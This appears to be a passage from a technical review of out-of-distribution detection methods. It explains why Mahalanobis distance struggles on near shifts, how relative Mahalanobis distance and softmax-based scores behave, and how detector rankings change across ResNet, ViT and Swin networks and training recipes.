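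Reversals are common within this group of 15. MSP has the lowest far AUROC but beats eight of the other 14 on near shifts, including KNN, ViM, ODIN and energy, though it beats energy by only 0.13 points. The other six, including ASH and ReAct, beat MSP on both near and far shifts.

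## Why Mahalanobis distance misses near shifts, and the relative version

In OpenOOD v1.5, Mahalanobis distance (MD) trails MSP by more on near shifts than on far ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the weakness on near shifts to noise from features unrelated to class. They proposed relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which subtracts most of that noise. But some far-novel inputs differ from the training data mainly in those same features, so a score that ignores the features can miss such inputs.

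### Directions that help and directions that add noise

The main case is a CIFAR-100 classifier that has to recognise CIFAR-10 images as novel. To see where MD goes wrong, Ren and colleagues split it into a sum. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, which are perpendicular directions in feature space. The eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features along $v_d$, measured around their own class means. The distance from the mean of class $c$ is then

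$$\mathrm{MD}_c(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\big(v_d^\top (h(x) - \mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_d}$$

where $D$ is the number of features. Each term is a squared displacement divided by its usual size, so a familiar input adds about 1 per direction, whether the variance there is large or small. Every direction gets the same say in the total, even if familiar and novel inputs look identical along it.

Ren and colleagues compared the average terms for the two sets of test images. In the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms than CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions, the averages were about the same. The terms in those directions vary randomly between images and together make up a large part of the total, so they obscure the difference in the top 120.

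If the features are Gaussian, the sum of $D$ terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$ for familiar inputs. Suppose novel inputs raise the sum by 20. With 100 directions, the standard deviation is about 14, so the novel inputs stand out reasonably well. With 600 directions, it is about 35, and most novel inputs are hard to distinguish from familiar ones.

To test the explanation, Ren and colleagues computed the distance using only some of the directions. As they included more of the top directions, the AUROC rose to 79.7% at 76 directions, then fell to 75% with all of them. When they dropped the top directions instead, the AUROC fell. This is good evidence that the later directions hurt detection on this pair of datasets. But finding the best cutoff requires novel images, so this isn't a practical fix.

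Ren and colleagues conjectured that the top 120 directions distinguish the classes and that the rest describe features shared by familiar and novel images. The number fits the conjecture fairly well, since the means of 100 classes can differ along at most 99 independent directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes the general rule that the covariance between $C$ class means has rank at most $C - 1$.

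### Subtracting a background distance

RMD removes the shared features without a cutoff. It compares the distance from the nearest class with the distance from the training set taken as one group:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x), \qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(x) = (h(x) - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the mean of all the training features and $\Sigma_0$ their covariance around it, both computed without class labels. The algorithm has four steps:

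1. Run the training inputs through the network and compute the class means $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$ from their features.
2. Compute $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ from the same features, ignoring the labels.
3. For a new input, compute its distance from each class and from the whole training set.
4. Subtract the second distance from the smallest of the first. A higher result means a more novel input.

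The method needs no retraining, no novel examples and no settings. It costs one more covariance matrix than MD.

The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio. Let $p_c$ be the Gaussian density with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $p_0$ be the one with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the Mahalanobis distance, minus half the logarithm of the covariance's determinant, minus a constant that depends only on $D$. Subtracting one logarithm from the other and rearranging gives

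$$\mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x) = -2 \log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_0(x)} + \log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma|$$

The two determinants are the same for every input and class, so they do not affect the ranking. RMD is therefore high when even the best class fits the input poorly compared with the broad background distribution.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a ratio should work better than a density. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on how likely it is among novel inputs relative to how likely it is among familiar ones, so the familiar density alone is not enough to determine it. RMD uses $p_0$ as a stand-in for the unknown distribution of novel inputs. This is in effect a guess that they are spread out much like the training set as a whole.

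Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) make this guess precise in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. Their statistical model always leaves some probability for a class nobody has seen before. Each class is a Gaussian with the same covariance, and the class means come from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. They prove that RMD closely tracks the log-odds that an input belongs to a new class, provided the classes are large and their means lie far apart compared with the spread within classes. Even then, a gap of up to $\log K$ can remain when there are $K$ classes. On this reading, RMD tests for a new class of the same general sort as the old ones, which is close to the definition of a near shift.

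### Which directions RMD keeps

A change of axes shows exactly what the subtraction removes. The total covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. One can therefore choose axes along which the features have variance 1 within classes and the class means are uncorrelated. Let $y_j$ be the input's coordinate on axis $j$, measured from the overall mean, let $m_{cj}$ be the coordinate of the mean of class $c$, and let $\gamma_j$ be the variance of the class means along that axis. Then

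$$\mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x) = \sum_j \left[ (y_j - m_{cj})^2 - \frac{y_j^2}{1 + \gamma_j} \right]$$

If the class means do not differ along an axis, then $\gamma_j$ and all the $m_{cj}$ are zero, and the term is $y_j^2 - y_j^2 = 0$, so the axis contributes nothing however far the input lies along it. If the class means differ a lot, $\gamma_j$ is large and the term is nearly the same as in MD. In between, the squared coordinate has a weight of $\gamma_j/(1+\gamma_j)$, which is one half when the class means vary as much as the features do within a class.

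At most $C - 1$ axes can keep any weight, so RMD for a CIFAR-10 classifier depends on no more than nine directions, even if the network has 512 features. The limit stops mattering when there are more classes than features. For example, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Linderman and colleagues used a vision transformer (ViT, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches) with 768 features. Every direction could therefore keep some weight.

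### A constructed example

The following example is artificial, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Two equally common classes have means at +3 and −3 on one axis, with variance 1 within each class. There are 100 further axes, each with mean 0 and variance 1 for both classes, so they carry no information about class. The within-class covariance is the identity matrix. The total covariance is the same except on the first axis, where the variance is 1 + 9 = 10. For an input with coordinate $u$ on the first axis and $w_1, \ldots, w_{100}$ on the others,

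$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = (|u| - 3)^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j^2, \qquad \mathrm{RMD}(x) = (|u| - 3)^2 - \frac{u^2}{10}$$

Familiar inputs have an average MD of 101 with a standard deviation of about 14. Their RMD averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

A near-novel input halfway between the classes, at $u = 0$, with ordinary values on the other axes, has an average MD of 109. That is only 8 more than the average for familiar inputs, well within their usual spread. Its RMD is 9, more than 6 standard deviations above the average for familiar inputs.

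Suppose a far-novel input looks like a member of one class on the first axis but has 6 added to its value on one of the other axes. This raises its MD by 36 on average, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The RMD stays the same, because its formula does not contain $w_j$.

| Novel input | MD: average rise | MD: AUROC | RMD: rise | RMD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the classes | 8 | about 65% | 9 | over 99.9% |
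| Displaced by 6 on an uninformative axis | 36 | about 94% | 0 | 50% |

The two detectors completely swap ranks even though they use the same features. This is an extreme case, because real far-novel inputs usually change the class-related features too.

### Why softmax has the same blind spot

MSP behaves like RMD on both of these inputs. The reason becomes clear from a classifier built on the assumptions behind MD, which Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write out. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance, and class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

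$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(a_c^\top h(x) + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k^\top h(x) + b_k)}, \qquad a_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log \beta_c$$

This has the same form as the last layer of a neural network followed by softmax. Expanding the square in $\mathrm{MD}_c(x)$ produces a term $h(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h(x)$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the class distances. A direction in which all the class means agree adds the same amount to each distance, so it does not affect the probabilities.

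In the constructed example, the probability of the positive class is $1/(1 + e^{-6u})$. At the midpoint between the class means, it is 0.5, which gives the lowest MSP possible with two classes. At a class mean, MSP is within one ten-millionth of 1. Adding 6 on an uninformative axis doesn't change the probability, so MSP detects that shift no better than chance.

The model assumes Gaussian classes with one shared covariance, and real features only roughly fit this assumption. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider a shared covariance implausible because a linear layer compares inputs largely by angle, which leaves each class spread out along a different direction. Linderman and colleagues tested the assumption on a vision transformer's features for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The covariance matrices differed between classes by much more than sampling error would produce, and some classes had larger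 variances than average in almost every direction.

However, dropping the assumption does not reliably improve detection. Linderman and colleagues also let each class have its own covariance, pulling the estimates towards a common one. On near shifts, this raised the AUROC from 89.8% to 90.6% for CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 80.2% to 79.2% for CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class.

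Logit-based scores miss some shifts whether or not the Gaussian model holds. A classifier with ten classes has ten weight vectors in its last layer. If an input's features move in a direction perpendicular to all ten, every logit stays the same, and so do MSP, maximum logit and energy. With 512 features, at least 502 independent directions have this property.

MSP and RMD disagree when an input lies beyond a class mean, on the side away from the other class. At $u = 9$ in the constructed example, RMD is about 28, roughly 20 standard deviations above average, while MSP ranks the input as more familiar than the in-distribution inputs. The same happens with MSP in the first planar dataset of Tajwar and colleagues.

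Ren and colleagues simulated this outward kind of novelty in 1,024 dimensions, with class means at +1 and −1 on the first axis and a standard deviation of 0.25 on every axis. The novel inputs clustered around +3 and −3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. MD had an AUROC of 83.1%, which means it ranked about one pair in six wrongly, while RMD reached 100%. The simulation shows that noise can hide even a large displacement from MD, but its novel inputs would also be hard for MSP to detect, unlike inputs at the midpoint between the class means.

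Real classifiers make such confident mistakes too. Li and colleagues tested logit-based scores from ImageNet-trained classifiers on the "striped" images from Textures, a far dataset. The scores did about as well as chance because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects. In a smaller experiment, Li's team trained a network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

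### House numbers in the unused directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi did the far-shift counterpart to the CIFAR-100 analysis. Lee and colleagues had justified MD as a kind of classification confidence, using the Gaussian classifier above, but Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that it worked for a different reason. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features and sorted the directions in its feature space by variance. A simple classifier using only the first nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as one using all 512. A classifier using the other 503 reached 20.5%, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing.

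Those 503 directions alone were enough to detect house numbers about as well as the ordinary MD. The distance from the overall mean, computed without the first nine directions and without class labels, reached an AUROC of 93.94% on SVHN, compared with 93.92% for the ordinary MD. When Kamoi and Kobayashi measured distances from the nearest class mean instead, the first nine directions alone gave 88.09% and the rest gave 94.05%. So house numbers also differ from familiar images in the class-related directions, but less clearly.

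This matters for RMD because it subtracts $\mathrm{MD}_0$, the distance from the training set as one group. $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is itself a detector, which Kamoi and Kobayashi call the marginal Mahalanobis distance. On SVHN it did exactly as well as MD. When Ren and colleagues applied it to near shifts, it reached 83.81% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 but only 52.88% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. So RMD subtracts a quantity that is nearly all noise on the hardest of these tasks, but that could have detected the novel images by itself on SVHN.

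So RMD could plausibly do worse on far shifts, but it may not, because familiar and novel inputs may still differ enough in the directions it keeps for it to tell them apart. The 88% from nine directions suggests this. Ren and colleagues tested only near shifts, so their experiments don't measure any loss on far shifts, though later benchmarks do.

There is some direct evidence that class-related and class-independent signals complement each other. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues with ODIN, which uses softmax probabilities. They tested one network trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the novel data and settings tuned on house numbers. ODIN reached 68.2%, the Mahalanobis detector 71.9%, and the combination 86.4%.

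### What RMD gained on near shifts

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on images, bacterial DNA and text. The genomics task uses sequences of 250 letters from 10 familiar and 60 novel classes of bacteria. The CLINC task uses short requests to a digital assistant, some of which match none of the intents it supports. The table shows eight of their results as AUROC percentages. It has no MSP results for networks without fine-tuning, because those networks have not learned to output probabilities for the task's classes.

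| Familiar data | Novel data | Network | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Genomics | New bacteria | Convolutional network, trained from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
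| CLINC | Unknown intents | BERT, pretrained only | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| Genomics | New bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |
| CLINC | Unknown intents | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |

For networks trained from scratch, MD does clearly worse than MSP, while RMD does slightly better. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, RMD beats MD by 6.1 points but MSP by only 0.9. With the datasets swapped, it beats MSP by 0.4. Ren and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so both leads over MSP could be due to chance. The gains over MD on genomics (15.9 points) and on CLINC with untuned BERT, a pretrained language model (16.5 points), are far too large to be due to chance.

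The idea also works without the Gaussian assumption. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalizing flows, which can represent more complicated distributions. The class density alone reached 76.1%, and dividing it by the background density raised this to 78.3%. Both the improvement and the final score were lower than with Gaussians.

Fine-tuning can make the relative version unnecessary. With the fine-tuned ViT, plain MD beats RMD by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 points in the other direction, where MD reaches 99.87%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labelled data makes most of the features informative about class, so subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ would remove little noise and might discard useful information. In genomics, however, MD detects new bacteria only slightly better than chance, even though the fine-tuned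 BERT classifies familiar ones with 89.8% accuracy.

For BiT, a large pretrained convolutional network, Ren and colleagues report identical results on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning: 81.37% for MD and 84.60% for RMD. This looks like a copying error, so the BiT results cannot help settle the question.

### How training makes MD worse

On genomics, MD performed worse as the network became more accurate. After 50,000 training steps, the convolutional network classified 82.2% of test sequences correctly, and MD had an AUROC of 66.2%. After 500,000 steps, test accuracy had risen to 85.7% and training accuracy to 99.96%, but MD's AUROC had dropped to 53.1%. RMD's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

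MD declined similarly when BERT was fine-tuned. It peaked at 77.5% early on, when test accuracy was 84.0%, and ended at 55.9%. RMD ended at 72.0%, below MD's peak, so it doesn't fully reverse the decline. But stopping training at MD's peak would give a less accurate classifier, and finding that peak would require examples of novel bacteria. With RMD, the usual rule of training until accuracy settles also works for the detector.

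Ren and colleagues do not explain why MD declines. One plausible explanation is that a network with nearly perfect training accuracy packs its training features tightly around the class means. The covariance matrix is computed from those features, so it has very small variances in many directions. New inputs, familiar or not, cluster less tightly, and dividing by the small variances magnifies their random differences. Much of the same noise would appear in $\mathrm{MD}_0$ and cancel in RMD.

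### How far the explanation carries over to other networks

Later work supports the main idea that class information can separate familiar from novel inputs where the total distance fails. *MahaVar* (2026) compares an input's distances from all the class means. Familiar inputs lie close to one mean and far from the others, while novel inputs lie fairly far from all of them, so their distances vary less from class to class. This pattern held on every novel dataset tested with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Noise that adds the same amount to every class distance changes neither this variance nor RMD. Since the pattern held on every dataset, far-novel images evidently tend to differ from familiar ones in the class-related directions as well.

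Other detectors differ in what they do with the remaining directions. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) goes further than RMD. Its signal for near shifts uses 16 directions chosen for the predicted class and discards everything outside them. As the title suggests, the signal is meant to be added to another detector. *WDiscOOD* (2023) keeps both parts. It splits the features into directions that distinguish the classes and a remainder that does not, measures a distance in each, and adds the two with a weight. That approach avoids the blind spot in principle, but someone has to choose the weight. (*Mahalanobis++* (2025) blames a different flaw, the varying length of feature vectors.)

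High-variance directions are not always the most useful for detection. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) repeated the analysis by direction for vision transformers on ImageNet. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions to reach their best results, while others needed nearly all of them. In a ViT pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection, the low-variance directions contributed most to detection, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the RMD formula, which weights each direction by how much the class means differ relative to the variance within classes, whatever the size of that variance.

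RMD also gives mixed results on these networks. On NINCO, one of the two near datasets for ImageNet, it had a lower FPR95 than MD in 17 of the 22 transformers that Janiak and colleagues tested. On SSB-hard, the other near dataset, its FPR95 was higher than MD's in 17 of the 22, though often by less than a point. The largest gains on NINCO came from networks that weren't fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the pretrained ViT, for example, RMD cut the FPR95 from 64.1% to 45.1%. This fits the conjecture that fine-tuning removes the noise, but RMD raised the FPR95 on NINCO from 42.4% to 57.7% in DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features without labels and also had no fine-tuning.

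Li and colleagues estimated how much MD could improve with the right choice of directions. For four ImageNet classifiers, they used the novel images themselves to find the most useful 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions. This raised MD's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so noise from irrelevant directions remains a serious problem in larger networks. RMD achieved some of this improvement in the two ResNets, but little or none in the two ViTs, where it sometimes did worse than plain MD.

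A likely reason is that RMD's directions are based only on the familiar data. That data can show how the known classes differ from each other, but a novel class may differ from them in other directions. Li and colleagues found that no fixed choice of directions was best for all three of their test sets, which were a group of novel ImageNet categories, Textures and iNaturalist. When they selected the best 32 directions for the ImageNet categories, MD improved on those categories but got considerably worse on the other two sets.

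Sometimes no direction in feature space separates novel images from familiar ones, so reweighting the features cannot help. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs, so the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. MD reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

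## The same detectors on different networks

Mahalanobis distance (MD) performs worse than MSP on both near and far shifts with ResNet-50, but better on both with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, even though the images and formulas are the same. Two detectors can also reverse rank between near and far shifts on one network and keep the same order on another.

### Three networks trained on ImageNet-1K

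*Don't Replace, Complement* reports the near and far AUROC of 18 existing detectors before adding its own signal to them. It uses the ImageNet datasets from OpenOOD v1.5, and its main comparison covers one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. In ViT-B/16, every layer can pass information between any two image patches. In Swin-T, each layer passes information only between patches in the same small window, and the windows shift from layer to layer. All three networks are public, were trained on ImageNet-1K, and were not fine-tuned before the test.

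| Score | ResNet-50, near / far | Swin-T, near / far | ViT-B/16, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 76.75 / 86.30 | 73.52 / 86.04 |
| Energy | 75.89 / 89.47 | 73.23 / 81.32 | 62.41 / 78.98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 / 74.10 | 75.20 / 91.51 | 79.03 / 92.65 |
| KNN | 68.56 / 90.30 | 71.40 / 89.24 | 73.93 / 90.71 |
| ViM | 72.04 / 92.61 | 75.31 / 93.26 | 77.03 / 92.93 |
| ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 46.47 / 44.64 | 53.21 / 51.56 |

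On Swin-T, MSP beats MD by 1.6 points on near shifts but trails it by 5.2 on far ones. This reversal disappears on FPR95, where lower is better, because MD also does better on near shifts, with 68.8% against 71.1%. The reversals of KNN and ViM against MSP appear on both Swin-T and ResNet-50, and on both metrics. ViT-B/16 shows no reversals against MSP, because MD, KNN and ViM all beat it on both kinds of shift, though KNN leads by only 0.4 points on near ones.

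The ranking again differs between far datasets, which the averages don't show. On ResNet-50, MD scores higher than MSP on Textures (89.8% against 82.4%) but lower on iNaturalist (63.3% against 88.4%) and OpenImage-O (69.2% against 84.9%). If Textures were the only far dataset, MD and MSP would show an ordinary reversal between near and far shifts on this network.

MSP's AUROC changes little from one network to another, varying by 3.2 points on near shifts and 1.1 on far ones, while MD's varies by almost 24 points on near shifts alone. Changes in how the two scores rank against each other therefore come mostly from MD.

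ASH changes even more. It is the best detector on ResNet-50, but it performs at about chance on ViT-B/16 and below chance on Swin-T, where it tends to rate novel images as more familiar than familiar ones. A likely reason is that ASH discards the lower activations. In ResNet-50 these are close to zero and carry little information, because the network's features are never negative. A transformer's features can be negative, so the lower activations can include large negative values, which may matter as much as large positive ones.

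Energy does about as well as MSP or better on ResNet-50, but it does worse than MSP on both transformers, for near and far shifts. On ViT-B/16, the gap on near shifts is 11.1 points. So using the overall size of the logits, which helped Liu and colleagues tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, can also make detection worse.

The three networks differ in training as well as architecture. Transformers usually train with stronger augmentation, such as blending pairs of images, so we can't tell from this comparison whether architecture or training causes the changes of 20 points or more. Those changes are far too large to be noise. But the comparison includes only one trained network of each type, so MSP's narrow lead over MD on Swin-T could easily disappear with another training run.

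### A network trained from scratch and a pretrained one

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared VGG-13, an older convolutional design that they trained from scratch, with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned. They used four sets of familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader ones, and TinyImageNet. The novel datasets fall into their CLIP-based near, mid and far groups. For the CIFAR classifiers, the near group consists of another CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet, the mid group of SVHN and several sets of scenes, and the far group of Places365 and Textures. (The mid group includes the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD v1.5 left out.)

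Their main metrics are two versions of the area under the risk-coverage curve, rather than AUROC. The curve tracks errors among the accepted inputs as more are accepted, starting with the most confident. An accepted novel image counts as an error. The area under the curve summarises the errors over all possible thresholds, so lower is better.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then ranked the detectors separately for each combination of novel dataset, training method and metric, and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. For each kind of shift, this produced a top group of detectors with no significant difference in average rank. Reporting a group is more cautious than naming a winner, but the ranks don't show how much better one detector performed than another.

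Several of the detectors in the top groups are new here:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| CTM | The largest cosine between the input's features and the weight vector of any class |
| fDBD | The average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by their distance from the overall training mean |
| NNGuide | Negative energy, multiplied by the input's similarity to its nearest training features, with more weight on confident neighbours |
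| GradNorm | The size of the gradient in the last layer when the target is an equal probability for every class |
| Kernel PCA error | How poorly a curved surface fitted to the training features reproduces the input's features |

On VGG-13, energy, maximum logit and NNGuide are regularly in the top group for near shifts. On mid and far shifts, energy and maximum logit appear in that group less often, fDBD and CTM appear more often, and NNGuide remains. CTM does especially well when the familiar data is TinyImageNet, which has the most classes. The decline of energy and maximum logit matches the usual direction of the reversals on ResNet-50, where scores that rely only on logits do relatively better on near shifts.

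On the ViT, GradNorm and kernel PCA error are competitive on near, mid and far shifts. GradNorm does better with more classes, and kernel PCA error does better with fewer. ViM is often in the top group on near and far shifts but not on mid ones.

GradNorm's success is surprising, because on ViT-B/16 in the ImageNet comparison it is below chance, at 39.3% on near shifts and 41.8% on far ones. Its formula shows how this can happen:

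$$\mathrm{GradNorm}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\, \lVert h(x) \rVert_1 \sum_{c=1}^{C} \big| 1 - C\, p_c(x) \big|$$

Here $\lVert h(x) \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations. A higher score indicates a more familiar input. The sum over classes is zero when all the probabilities are equal and grows as the network becomes more confident. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image one probability of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, and a novel image one of 0.55 and nine of 0.05. The sums are 16.2 for the familiar image and 9 for the novel one, which is the correct order. However, if the novel image's features are twice as large as the familiar image's, the novel image gets the higher score.

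Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that the features of a fine-tuned ViT contain a large component left over from pretraining that is unrelated to the new classes and distorts GradNorm. They remove much of it by projecting the features onto the main directions of the training data, or of the predicted class, before computing the score. The projected versions do much better than the plain one, so GradNorm's place in the top groups is weak evidence about the plain score in the ImageNet comparison. They also tried GradNorm in four forms and ViM in only one, so GradNorm had more chances to reach a top group.

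### Neural collapse

To explain why the two networks favour different detectors, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use neural collapse, a pattern that the last layer of a classifier tends to approach late in training. It has four parts:

1. The features of each class contract around the class mean, until the variation within classes is tiny compared with the distances between them.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them is then $-1/(C-1)$. For three classes this is −0.5, an angle of 120°. For 200 classes the angle is almost exactly 90°.
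3. The weight vector of each class lines up with the mean of that class.
4. As a result, the classifier simply chooses the class with the nearest mean.

In a fully collapsed network, a familiar input has a cosine of about 1 with the weight vector of its class. A novel input that lies between the classes has a lower cosine with every weight vector, and CTM uses this difference to detect it. With three classes, for instance, an input whose direction is halfway between two class means has a cosine of 0.5 with each.

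The maximum logit also depends on the length of the features. Suppose the largest logit of a typical familiar input is 1, ignoring the constants in the last layer. An input whose best cosine is $q$ and whose features are $r$ times the usual length then has a largest logit of $qr$. A near-novel image with $q = 0.6$ and features of ordinary length has a logit of 0.6, so both CTM and maximum logit can detect it. A far-novel image with the same cosine but features twice as long has a logit of 1.2, so maximum logit rates it as more familiar than a typical image from the training classes. CTM still gives it 0.6. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier infer from the rankings that unusually long features cause energy and maximum logit to fail on far shifts. NNGuide has the same weakness because one of its two factors depends on length.

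The table shows two measures of how closely each network approaches collapse. The first is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, which would be 0 at full collapse. The second is the cosine between the weights and the class means as a whole, which would be 1 at full collapse. The cosine is calculated from the reported distance.

| Familiar data | Spread within classes, VGG-13 / ViT | Weights and means, VGG-13 / ViT |
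|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 / 0.0120 | 0.98 / 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, merged classes | 0.0095 / 0.0152 | 0.97 / 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 / 0.0124 | 0.94 / 0.57 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0021 / 0.0372 | 0.98 / 0.44 |

VGG-13 is closer to collapse throughout, most clearly in the alignment of weights and means. In the ViT, a class's weight vector points in a rather different direction from its mean, so similarity to either is a poor guide to how typical an input is. Kernel PCA error avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that each class has one representative direction. The table also fits CTM's success on TinyImageNet, where VGG-13 has by far the smallest spread within classes.

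The explanation works less well for CIFAR-100. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute CTM's weaker results there partly to a lack of contraction within classes, but the spread within classes is slightly smaller than for CIFAR-10. Their other reason, the weaker alignment of weights and means, agrees with the measurements. fDBD could help in that case because it measures distance from the actual decision boundaries.

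The collapse explanation rests on eight combinations of network and training data, and collapse was measured alongside the rankings it is meant to explain. A direct test would vary the degree of collapse while keeping the architecture and pretraining fixed. Collapse may also help explain why MD got worse with longer training on bacterial DNA. MD's strong results on ViT-B/16 would be consistent with weaker collapse, but measurements from the fine-tuned ViT don't show what happens in a different network.

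### Novel classes in the pretraining data

VGG-13 and the fine-tuned ViT differ in architecture, training method and pretraining data. Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as "novel". TinyImageNet comes from ImageNet, so the ViT had probably already been trained on most of the classes used as near-novel images for a CIFAR classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check for such overlap. They also explain that it could affect detection because, if pretraining covers dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes but fine-tuning covers only dogs, the new boundary around "dog" may enclose all four.

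*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a standard near shift, it raised the AUROC from a previous best of 85% to more than 96%. But ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of dog, cat and truck, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so the pretrained network had already seen some of the classes that were new to the CIFAR-100 classifier. The result is good evidence that pretraining helps when it covers the relevant objects, and weaker evidence that it helps with objects absent from both ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-100.

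### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet) but different training methods. Some networks were trained on adversarial images, others with various augmentations, contrastive learning, or longer, more elaborate recipes. The eight novel datasets fall into four categories: the near and far groups from OpenOOD, an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

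Krumpl's team used analysis of variance to find out what makes AUROC vary. This method divides the total variation among the factors and their interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose detector A reaches 90% on one network and 80% on a second, while detector B reaches 80% on the first and 90% on the second. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both networks, so all the variation comes from the interaction.

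The category of shift explained 34.2% of the variation, and the interaction between network and detector explained 21.1%. The network and the detector each explained far less by themselves. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near datasets, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%. They suggest that near shifts partly hide the interaction because all detectors do fairly badly on them.

The 34.2% mostly reflects how hard each category is for detectors in general, not changes in their rank. A reversal on every network would show up in the interaction between detector and shift category, one of four remaining terms that together account for about 25% of the variation. A reversal on only some networks would contribute to the three-way interaction, which accounts for 8.7%. All these shares depend on the choice of networks and datasets, because heavily altered networks or images as distant as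 handwritten digits add variation that a narrower test would not have.

No detector came close to ranking first on every network. SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales activations, had the best mean rank, 5.15 out of 21. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on networks of that kind, and newer recipes change the activation patterns that these methods use. fDBD was more stable, losing an average of 2.2 points relative to the original network. The detector based on Gram matrices lost only 1.7 points and had a mean rank of 6.54.

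The Gram detector's poor results in OpenOOD v1.5 cast doubt on its older rank reversal with MSP, but they may reflect the implementation. Krumpl and colleagues, who got good results with Gram, chose a different version of the code because it follows the original method and uses the network's intermediate layers. OpenOOD's version evidently does not, so the older reversal could be real.

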